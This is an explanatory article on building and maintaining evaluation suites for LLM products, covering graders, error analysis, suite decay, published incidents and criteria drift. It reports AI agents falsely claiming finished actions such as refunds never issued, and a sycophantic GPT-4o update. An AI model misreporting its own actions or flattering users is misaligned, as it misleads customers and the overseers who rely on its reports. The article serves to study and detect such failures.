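# Maintaining LLM evaluation suites: from failures people notice to automated judges and code checks

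## What an evaluation suite contains and how a failure becomes a test

An evaluation suite is a set of tests that a team runs repeatedly on a system built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chat assistants. As with tests for ordinary software, the team runs the suite after changing the system to check that it still works. LLMs are harder to test because they can word a correct answer in many different ways and can handle the same request well in one run and badly in the next. Comparing each output with a stored correct answer rarely works, so much of the effort goes into deciding what counts as a pass and who or what should judge it.

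### The parts of a suite

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of the usual vocabulary. A *task* is one test, with fixed inputs and a stated condition for success. Each attempt at a task is a *trial*, and because outputs vary between runs, teams often run several trials per task. The *trace* (also called a transcript or trajectory) is the full record of one trial: the messages, the calls the system made to outside tools, the data it retrieved and its final output. The *outcome* is the state of things when the trial ends, such as whether a booking now exists in a database.

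A *grader* is whatever decides if an output passes. It can be a person, an *LLM judge* (a language model prompted to grade another system's output against a written criterion), or a *code check* (a test in ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same input). One task can have several graders. Anthropic's sample task, a refund for a frustrated customer, has an LLM judge for empathy and clarity, a code check that the refund went through, another that the assistant verified the customer's identity first, and a limit of ten turns.

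The *harness* is the software that runs the tests, collects the outputs, calls the graders and adds up the scores. Engineers also use "harness" for the software that turns a model into an "agent" by letting it call tools and act over several steps. A suite tests the model and this second kind of harness together, because customers use them together.

### A product's own tests and public benchmarks

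Headlines about AI test scores are nearly always about public benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks such as graduate-level science questions. A product's own suite is narrower. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a question-and-answer page that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, uses the example of an agent that cancels orders. Tests for that agent might check whether it picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on science questions gives little information about either.

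People who build such products seem to agree. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from the first half of 2025 with 19 practitioners, most of whom built on models that other companies had trained. Several looked at leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running the big benchmark suites on a finished product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

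Teams that have no use for public benchmarks may not have built their own suite either. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) looked closely at 20 deployed agents and found that 15 had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and showing different versions to different customers. Four of the other five built their sets from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The sample is small and a year old, but it suggests that well-kept suites are rarer than the amount of advice about them implies.

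### A refund that nobody issued

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for her money back. The assistant looks up the order, reads the returns policy, and replies that it has refunded $48 to her card. But it never called the refund tool, and the shop's refunds table has no row for the order. The conversation looks like good service, and the customer is satisfied until she sees that her card statement shows no refund.

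The lamp case is invented, but failures of this type are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Advani calls this "false success" and looked for it in 9,876 recorded runs of τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service. It made up 45–48% of the failed runs in the airline and retail tasks. The label is somewhat broader than the lamp case because it covers any failed run whose closing message claims a completed action. It could therefore include a run in which the agent did issue a refund but got another part of the job wrong.

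Other counts support the same conclusion, but they use different denominators and can't be compared directly with that figure. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the failures reported by users of AI agents involved agents misreporting their own actions. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four models without tools, and 8.7% of the responses still claimed an action that never happened, such as "Done! I've set a reminder".

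What these cases have in common is a gap between the words in the trace and the state of the database. The benchmark family that Advani used exists largely to measure across that gap. In the original, *τ-bench* (2024), the agent can read or change the shop's database only through a fixed set of tools. When the simulated conversation ends, as *Counsel* (2026) explains, the benchmark compares the final database with a known goal state and also checks that the agent told the customer what it had to, such as a price. A fluent claim of success earns nothing if the rows are wrong. (The current version is τ³-bench, which *ARGUS* (2026) describes as a corrected τ²-bench. Benchmarks need maintenance too.)

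Reading the whole trace reveals a missing tool call, but it doesn't reveal every failure. The assistant might call the refund tool, receive "accepted" and report success before the payment system rejects the transfer. The trace would show no error. hamel.dev therefore recommends separate checks on the choice of tool, the details passed to it, the result it returned and the state it left behind.

The lamp failure can enter a suite in three forms. It starts as a reviewer's note, something like "tells her the refund is done, nothing in the refunds table". From the note somebody can write a question for an LLM judge: did the assistant tell the customer that a refund had been issued, although no refund call in the trace succeeded? Yes means fail. And it can become a query, run after the assistant has finished:

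```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM refunds
WHERE order_id = 4417 AND amount = 48.00 AND status = 'processed';
```

The test passes if the count is exactly one, since zero means no refund and two means the shop paid twice. The harness has to restore the database before each trial, because a row left over from an earlier run would let the assistant pass without doing anything.

These three forms test slightly different things. The note and the judge's question are about a false statement. The query is about a missing refund, so it would also fail an assistant that truthfully said it couldn't issue one. This difference can affect many runs. Of 1,730 failed runs in Advani's data, he classed 616 as false success and 753 as honest failure, with the rest unclear, and the benchmark's own pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish between them. In a staged test where the customer is owed $48, the shop may be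 happy to fail both false success and honest failure. On live traffic, the query is of little use alone because most customers aren't owed a refund. An empty result is evidence of a false statement only if a separate check of the reply finds a claim that a refund was issued.

### People, judges and code compared

| Grader | Evidence it works from | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The trace, plus anything else the reviewer can open | Roughly a minute per output at a brisk pace, often of an expert's time | Fatigue, and disagreement with other reviewers |
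| LLM judge | Whatever the prompt contains | A few seconds and a fraction of a cent per verdict, plus the labelled examples needed to test it | Taking confident wording for finished work |
| Code check | The fields its programmer named | Almost nothing per run, plus the time to write it | Rejecting good answers in an unexpected form, and missing faults outside those fields |

A grader can accept a bad output, which is a *false pass*, or reject a good one, which is a *false fail*. To count either mistake, a team needs *reference labels*, which are verdicts from a trusted person that the team treats as correct. A suite therefore still needs human review even when people no longer grade most outputs.

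An LLM judge is cheap to run. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) paid $1.56 per thousand calls for a strong judge and about an eighth of that for a weak one, on short inputs of about 600 tokens (word fragments). Long traces cost more. The larger expense is labelling examples by hand, and hamel.dev advises labelling 100 to 200 for each type of failure before trusting a judge with it.

The evidence on how well judges catch failures like the refund one is discouraging. Advani gave five models the recorded conversations and used AUROC to measure how well their scores separated false successes from genuine ones. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. The judges gave too much weight to a confident closing message, and supplying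 the correct task specification didn't help, which suggests that missing information wasn't the main problem. This result should be treated with caution because the judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's best models, and because Advani asked them whether the whole task was complete, a much broader question than the one about the lamp.

A judge can use information beyond what is in its prompt. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that can run their own checks before giving a verdict. Such a judge could look in the refunds table, but it would need more calls and could go wrong in more places.

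Code checks have the opposite weakness. They can reject a correct answer over a detail that doesn't matter. When Anthropic first ran its model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, the model scored 42%. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, the score was 95%. The grader doesn't account for the whole increase, since the repairs also addressed ambiguous and unreproducible tasks and gave the model a less restrictive setup. Still, the first score badly understated the model's ability.

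### Why a suite decays when nobody edits it

An evaluation suite can become worse at measuring over a year even if the team changes none of its files, because four things around it will have changed.

The most visible changes are to the system itself. Developers rewrite prompts and swap models, and providers change configurations. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, warns that these configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that total scores barely reveal. New models also phrase things differently, which can weaken checks that rely on wording. Advani's simple detector of false success, built from word patterns, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When he trained it on runs from 2024 and tested it on newer ones, the AUROC was 0.73, though differences between the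 two versions of the benchmark may account for some of the drop. Better models can also find solutions that a test didn't anticipate. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Once a system passes nearly every test, the suite is saturated and can no longer show improvement.

Users' requests also change. If the lamp shop starts selling subscriptions, customers will ask for refunds for half a month, and a suite full of tests about broken lamps will keep passing while those requests fail.

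The judge is usually a model that another company hosts, so it can change without notice. Li points out that a score may therefore fall because the product got worse or because the judge changed.

Lastly, people's standards change, often as a result of grading outputs, an effect known as criteria drift. In hamel.dev's example, a refund agent hands cases to a human, as the policy requires. A reviewer might realise how frustrating customers find this only after reading a few of the conversations.

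Code checks avoid the problem of a changing judge, but they can still have the other problems. If a developer renames the status "processed" to "settled", the refund query will fail every correct refund from then on.

### Person, judge, code: a common path

Many teams move from human review towards automation. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a "formalization journey" from informal "vibe checks" through explicit criteria to repeatable tests. One of their interviewees followed this route: he analysed his own reactions to outputs and gave the resulting list to an LLM as grading criteria. Most of the teams that had started this process hadn't got as far as they wanted. According to Anthropic, the video-editing company Descript moved from manual grading to LLM judges, with its product team writing the criteria and people periodically recalibrating the judges.

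That sequence would usually be a poor choice, though. Anthropic and hamel.dev both advise using code wherever it can settle the matter, and hamel.dev adds that such direct checks need no human labels. Once a reviewer has spotted the missing refund, and the shop has a refunds table, the sensible next step for a staged test is probably to query that table. Adding a judge in between would cost more and, on Advani's evidence, might well do worse.

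Other failures, such as an apology that sounded insincere, should not become code checks because no data field records them. In the survey part of *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% of 31 respondents used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks (they could name more than one). The interviews suggest that rule-based checks were the least common of the three because support, personnel and compliance work calls for expertise that simple checks don't capture. Some agents' mistakes also take time to show up. An AI agent handling insurance, for example, may make a mistake that becomes visible only as a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval.

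NAAIMES, however, warns that the decision to automate favours what a machine can score over what the team wanted to know. It asks evaluators to make that decision explicitly and to validate automated scores against human judgment. The lamp shop could write fifty queries like the one above in an afternoon and still not test whether customers understood what the assistant told them.

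## How people find failures

The lamp shop would have to read its customers' conversations to find out what they misunderstood. Practitioners call this *error analysis* when it is done in an organised way. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) rank it above every other part of evaluation because it shows a team which tests to write. They teach the course on which hamel.dev's question-and-answer page is based.

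### Reading, noting, grouping and counting

Someone who knows the customers reads a batch of traces and writes a free-form note on what went wrong in each. Husain and Shankar call this "open coding", a term from qualitative social research. They then group similar notes into named failure types ("axial coding") and count the traces in each group. They keep reading traces and revising the groups until more traces no longer add failure types or change the existing ones. Researchers call that point theoretical saturation, which is unrelated to a saturated suite.

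Beginners should note only the first failure in each trace, because early errors cause later ones. If the assistant looks up the wrong order, what it then says about the price and delivery date will be wrong too. The note only needs to say what happened, such as "Tells her the refund is done, nothing in the refunds table". The cause can wait until the team knows which failures matter. hamel.dev advises recording problems that aren't the model's fault as well, such as a tracking link that nobody built.

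Suppose the shop reads 100 traces and finds something wrong in 30. In 11 of those, the assistant quoted an old returns policy, and in eight it asked for an order number the customer had already given. Three others look unrelated: the assistant reported a refund that has no row in the table, an address update that was never made, and a message passed to the warehouse, which it can't contact. Someone has to recognize that all three are claims of an action that never happened and group them together, rather than file them under refunds, addresses and delivery, because the grouping determines what the later tests will check.

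The counts are only a rough guide to priorities. Three false claims may do more harm than eleven outdated policies, and Anthropic suggests ranking failures by their effect on users. Noting only the first failure in each trace also skews the counts. A false claim of success usually comes near the end of a conversation, so it won't be counted if the same trace contains an earlier failure. Husain and Shankar allow readers to note every independent failure if they have time, which seems worth doing for failures like the lamp one.

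Some evidence supports writing notes before choosing categories. In Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), expert annotators marked the faulty steps in about 50 failed τ-bench runs. They agreed closely on where the errors were (0.865, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all when they had to pick an error type from a fixed list (0.094). Classifying their free-text notes afterwards gave an agreement of 0.759. Longer runs are harder to annotate. Trained annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) agreed only moderately on which steps were errors (0.538 on a similar scale), in runs that averaged 27 steps, about twice as many as Atla's.

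Husain and Shankar suggest collecting about 100 varied traces and reading the first 30 without help from a model. On hamel.dev they add that teams typically repeat the review every two to four weeks and should read 10 to 20 traces a week in between. These numbers come from their experience with clients, not from an experiment. Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, his notes on the course, reports Husain's explanation that 100 is just a "magic number" to get people started. He also says that reading 100 traces takes roughly an hour, or 36 seconds each, which sounds feasible for short chats but not for a 27-step agent run.

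### What a sample of 100 misses

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of traces and a team reads *n* traces picked at random, the chance that at least one contains the failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure occurs in 1% of traces and the team reads 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 30 traces | In 100 | In 300 | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
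|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of traces | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by *p*. So when a reader stops finding new kinds of failure, they have probably seen all the common ones but can conclude little about the rare ones. If the lamp shop handles 2,000 conversations a day, a failure in 1% of them affects 20 customers daily.

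These figures are optimistic because they assume that the reader recognises the failure every time. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) assumes that human reviewers catch 80% of the flaws in front of them. On that assumption, the chance of noticing a 1% failure in 100 traces drops from 63% to 55%. The paper calculates that a team needs about 75 transcripts without a flaw to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more.

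A reader can also easily dismiss a single odd trace as a fluke. Two occurrences begin to look like a pattern, but a failure that affects 1% of traces has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in a sample of 100.

### Choosing which traces to read

Reading 3,000 traces to find one rare failure is usually impractical, so teams try to select the traces most likely to contain it. hamel.dev lists five methods and the main weakness of each. The last column applies each method to the lamp conversation.

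| Method | What it selects | Main weakness | Would it find the lamp trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any trace, with equal probability | Small batches miss rare cases | Only by luck |
| Clustering | Examples from each group of similar traces | The groups depend on which features the team compares | Probably not, since it reads like any successful refund |
| Outliers | Extremes, such as slow replies or many tool calls | Extremes may have nothing to do with quality | Unlikely, since the conversation is short and ordinary |
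| Flagged by a model | Traces that a classifier rates as likely failures | It favours problems it already knows how to find | Yes, if somebody has described this failure to it |
| User complaints | Traces with negative feedback | Users don't report everything | Only after the customer checks her card statement |

According to Anthropic, complaints are also sparse, lean towards severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. The best search for the lamp failure would list every conversation in which the assistant mentions a completed refund but the refunds table has no matching row. But somebody has to suspect the failure before they can write that search, so hamel.dev recommends keeping some random traces in every batch, however good the other signals become.

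Targeted samples also distort the counts. Suppose a model flags 200 of 10,000 traces, and a person reads 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. She finds 25 failures among the flagged traces and one among the unflagged. Each flagged trace she read represents 4 traces and each unflagged one represents 196, so the weighted estimate is (25 × 4) + (1 × 196) = 296 failures, or about 3%, compared with 26% in her sample. Mohl and colleagues corrected their results in this way. Such estimates are fragile, since one trace accounts for two-thirds of the total in this example.

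A shop that hasn't launched its assistant has no traces to sample. In that case, hamel.dev suggests listing the ways requests differ (type of problem, customer's mood, earlier contact), combining them, and having a model turn each combination into a realistic message. Running those messages through the system produces traces to read. These traces can reveal failures but can't show how common each failure will be.

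### Letting a model read first

Reading traces is tedious, so many teams would like a model to do it. How well the model does depends a lot on how the traces are presented. When Atla gave a model whole τ-bench traces and asked which runs had failed, it caught 55% of the failures. With step-by-step notes added to each trace, it caught 72%.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) found a bigger difference in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They gave GPT-5.4 entire traces and asked it to identify the faulty steps. Only 29% of the steps it flagged in research tasks, and 7% in coding tasks, matched errors that people had marked. When the same model judged each step separately inside their own framework, the figures were 82% and 86%. This measure ignores errors that the model never flagged. Both teams work for companies that sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in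 such results, but they agree that whole traces are too much at once.

Mohl and colleagues, whose team included staff from the UK AI Security Institute, had less commercial interest in the result. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for flaws in benchmarks, such as answers left where the agent could read them. The models found between 17% and 93% of the cases that people confirmed, depending on the flaw and the model. Some false alarms occurred because the models lacked background information. For example, they reported absent software packages as a fault in CORE-Bench, where installing the packages is part of the task. Still, they found real flaws that people reading at random would probably have missed. Stronger models have come out since, but someone still has to give them a team's unwritten rules.

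A more serious worry is that a model's suggestions can sway the person who reads them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community discussions. Without help, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to 81–87%. These workers felt more confident but weren't any faster, and the rarest theme in the unaided labels became nearly five times as common. Using the assisted labels as the answer key raised GPT-4's score from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed, so a team that collects reference labels this way will overrate its judge.

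One small study suggests that a model's suggestions can influence experts too, though perhaps less than crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists listed the topics in a set of interviews. The two who saw a model's list ended up with 12 topics, compared with 27 for the two who didn't. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that the model had missed, most of them rare. With four people the gap could easily be chance, and a longer list isn't necessarily better, but the missed topics matter because error analysis is meant to find rare ones. Unlike the crowdworkers, the specialists saved time with suggestions, assigning topics more than twice as fast in a later task.

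In qualitative research, *TACT* (2026) also recommends that people form their own reading before they see a model's categories. Participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) warned that skipping the manual stage leaves researchers unfamiliar with their data. Husain and Shankar's rule about the first 30 traces follows the same reasoning. After those 30, they let an agent search the remaining traces for similar failures, and a person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

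Thirty traces are a small sample for that, though. They have only a 26% chance of including a given failure that occurs in 1% of traces, so the reader will see most rare failures, if at all, among traces that the model picked and described. It makes sense to keep reading a few random traces from every later batch without the model's help.

### What people noticed and the tests missed

Companies with far larger suites than the lamp shop's have also relied on people to notice failures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, the update did well on the company's test sets and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some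 expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the good test results and user feedback. By Sunday the 27th it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

User feedback was part of the cause. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it says such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A team that waits for complaints will be slow to find a failure that many users enjoy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

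Anthropic's case later that year began with complaints. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. A random sample of 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of including at least one of these, and its answer would have looked like any other bad answer. After an unrelated change on 29 August, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Users whose requests reached a wrong server tended to be sent back to it, so some had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

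Two more bugs appeared in late August. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. One bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. After users complained, the company added a code check for unexpected characters without first using an automated judge.

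Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three product changes. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. One change introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Another was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. The third shortened the model's default reasoning time. Tests had shown that this made results slightly worse, and Anthropic accepted the loss in return for speed, but users told the company that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

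These are the companies' own accounts. They cover only failures that somebody noticed, and they don't include the number of complaints that uncovered no failure. In both of Anthropic's cases, the early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints are a good reason to read traces, but on their own they are weak evidence that anything has changed.

### From a bad trace to a test case

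Once the lamp shop has found its bad trace, it needs to turn the trace into a test that the harness can run. The first step is to reproduce the failure. An engineer restores a copy of the database to its state before the conversation, when order 4417 had not yet been refunded, and replays the customer's messages several times. If the assistant makes the false claim in one run out of five, there is an 89% chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs.

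Reproducing a failure takes the settings as well as the messages, so it helps to save the model version, the prompt and the tool settings with each trace. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause of the idle-session bug, partly because two unrelated internal changes made it hard to reproduce. If the team still can't reproduce a failure, it can try to provoke it. Mohl and colleagues altered tasks to create flaws that were too rare to collect, and the shop could make its refund tool time out. A provoked failure shows what the assistant can do wrong but not how often it does.

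Next the engineer removes whatever isn't needed to reproduce the failure, such as the greeting or the questions about delivery, and reruns the case after each cut. Anthropic investigated Claude Code's prompt in much the same way, removing lines to see what each one did. The engineer also has to remove personal details, and hamel.dev advises checking that the edited trace still shows the same behaviour. *TraceDance* (2026) automatically builds tests from real agent sessions. The researchers removed identifying details but still couldn't publish the sessions, so outsiders can't rebuild the exact tests.

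The case then needs a pass or fail label, with the reason. Anthropic's standard is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict, and that the task should state everything the grader checks. Anthropic cites tasks from the evaluation group METR whose instructions were to reach a certain score but whose graders required exceeding it, so models lost marks for following the instructions. A reference solution, a known answer that passes every grader, exposes such mistakes. For the lamp case, it could be a short script that issues the $48 refund and sends a truthful reply.

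One failing case isn't enough, because an assistant that refunded everybody would pass it. Anthropic met this problem with web search: if the tests only reward searching, the model may end up searching for almost everything. Its team therefore added questions that the model should answer from memory. The lamp shop needs neighbouring cases too:

| Situation set up before the run | Right behaviour |
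|---|---|
| Lamp broken, refund due, refund tool works | Issues $48 once and says so |
| Same request, but the refund tool returns an error | Tells the customer that the refund hasn't gone through |
| The period for returns is over | Declines, and leaves the refunds table unchanged |
| A member of staff refunded the order yesterday | Says that the refund has been issued, and doesn't issue another |

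The last case would expose a flaw in the question written earlier for the LLM judge. The judge would fail a true reply because the trace would contain no refund call.

### Writing tests before anything has failed

Anthropic also recommends "eval-driven development", writing tests for abilities a system doesn't have yet and then working until it passes them. It argues that two engineers can read the same specification differently, and that writing a test forces them to resolve the difference. A team that writes its tests later has to work out what success means from a live product. When a new model arrives, a team that already has tests can quickly see which planned features have become possible.

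hamel.dev's answer to whether teams should work this way is "Generally no". An LLM can fail in so many ways that nobody can predict which ones will matter, so tests for imagined errors tend to waste effort. It makes an exception for rules where success is obvious in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor.

For a first suite, Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which is very similar to what Husain and Shankar teach. They disagree about features that don't work yet, where they are writing for different readers. Anthropic often builds features as bets on what models will do in a few months, and at that stage there may be few useful traces to read, while a company with a live assistant has thousands. Neither side compares teams that wrote tests early with teams that didn't.

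The incidents lend some support to both. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk, so somebody could have written a test for it before April 2025. But people would probably not have thought to check English answers for Thai characters in advance. Before launch, the lamp shop could have written a rule against telling customers about refunds that aren't in the table, but it would probably have had to read conversations to learn that customers hate being handed over to a human. Teams can reasonably write early tests for failures they can describe without having seen an output, as long as they still read outputs.

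## How human standards change during grading

Reading outputs can also change the reader's mind about what counts as a failure. Suppose the lamp shop's support lead starts with the rule that a reply fails if it claims a refund that isn't in the refunds table. Ten traces later she reads a reply telling a customer that the refund "is on its way", although the assistant never requested it. The reply doesn't quite claim that the shop has paid, but the customer will think so. She fails it, then remembers passing a similar one.

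### Nine people and 100 tweets

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this effect criteria drift. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write tests for LLM outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, some in code and some as prompts for a judge. Meanwhile the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

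Nine practitioners with experience of LLM products tried it. They received a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any answer that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed that some answers kept a hashtag such as "#Nike" while others gave just "Nike", and was no longer sure which the rule should forbid.

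Several people realised they needed to go back and change earlier grades. One person instead twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with previous grades. Labels kept consistent this way reflect a rule that the grader no longer believes in.

At the end, participants rated how well the chosen checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings ran from 1 to 6, with four above the midpoint, four below and one on it. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. The tool was also partly responsible. One participant didn't want Nike extracted from "#Nike" at all, and another wanted the name without the symbol. The tool gave both the same code check, which only looked for a "#".

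The study was small and covered single sessions, on a task that most participants hadn't chosen and none would have to maintain. Some of the drift may have come from people learning the task. Participants also had to give each output one overall mark in EvalGen, and three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind, which could make grades inconsistent even if standards stayed the same. The study therefore shows that criteria drift happens among experienced developers, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to teachers revising their marking schemes as they see more students' work.

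If they are right, the process is circular, because people need criteria to grade but have to grade to discover their criteria. hamel.dev therefore advises against writing a detailed rubric (a list of grading criteria) before reading any examples, since reviewers ticking off items can overlook problems that aren't on the list. Shankar helped develop that advice, so it isn't independent support for her study.

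### What later studies found

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) saw similar behaviour in *EvalAssist*, where 15 IBM employees wrote criteria for an LLM judge and revised them until they were satisfied. When the judge graded outputs one at a time, the most common revision (37%) was to make a definition more specific. One participant began with the rule that an email about an office party "should be inclusive" and later specified words such as "holiday" and "festive". But participants could see the judge's verdicts, so some may have been clarifying an unchanged standard that the judge had misapplied.

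A participant scoring patients in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) added age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more serious for children than for adults. In *iRULER* (2026), people found logical flaws in their own rubrics once they saw the rubrics applied to real writing.

Most changes may be modest. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared people's earlier and later descriptions of attempts to influence others. Depending on the question, 40% to 47% of the descriptions became broader, but people rarely changed their basic interpretation.

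### New standards or reactions to particular outputs

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the two stages that EvalGen mixed together. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services wrote criteria for three scenarios after reading only the prompts. They then read three models' answers to each prompt and revised their criteria.

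Both experts and lay users added criteria at the second stage, which supports the original finding. But their criteria became more alike, because people were reacting to the same answers. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing any answers, but afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 in nutrition and 1.8 in maths. After one answer opened by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required every answer to give its verdict "right away".

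Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or a form of overfitting, in which criteria suit the few outputs people have seen. Both probably occur. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet after reading an answer that recommended it. That rule would be useful for answers she hasn't read, but a rule based on one answer's layout might not be.

They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, which is almost the reverse of hamel.dev's advice. Neither source tests which order produces better grading. A reasonable compromise is for the expert to write a short list of what she would insist on in any answer, then read outputs and take free-form notes. If the notes lead to a new rule, she can try it on fresh outputs, preferably from a different model. If the rule fails answers she likes, it probably fits the first batch too closely. Ashktorab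 and colleagues similarly suggest showing people varied contexts so that their criteria don't become too specific.

A more radical objection is that graders may have no settled standard to drift from. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, people form a judgment from whichever aspect stands out at that moment. It suggests grading each aspect separately, which several EvalGen participants also wanted.

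Some changes are noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would come up again. The average score rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual scores varied so much that one person's rating would have to change by more than 4.4 points to be clear evidence of a real change. The importance people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably. Despite the title, this looks more like inconsistency than a shift in one direction.

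Inconsistency can still mislead a team. Zhang and colleagues tuned an idea-selection system to the first round of ratings, and its new selections scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. But the repeated idea's score had risen by more than that, so the apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the shift in ratings. If the lamp shop changed the assistant's prompt in a week when its reviewer was more lenient, it could likewise mistake the leniency for an improvement.

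People seem to grade more consistently when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay, their ratings never changed by more than one point. But different annotators agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning (0.33, where 0 is chance).

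### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose the support lead and a colleague separately grade the same 100 outputs. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of outputs they give the same verdict.

| | Colleague passes | Colleague fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead passes** | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| **Lead fails** | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 outputs, or 88%. That sounds good, but each of them passes 86% of outputs, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Both would pass an output 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of the time and both would fail it 0.14 × 0.14 = 2% of the time, which makes 76% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, then

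κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*) = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. These two graders were halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They didn't score higher because the lead failed 14 outputs and her colleague agreed about only eight of them, as the table shows.

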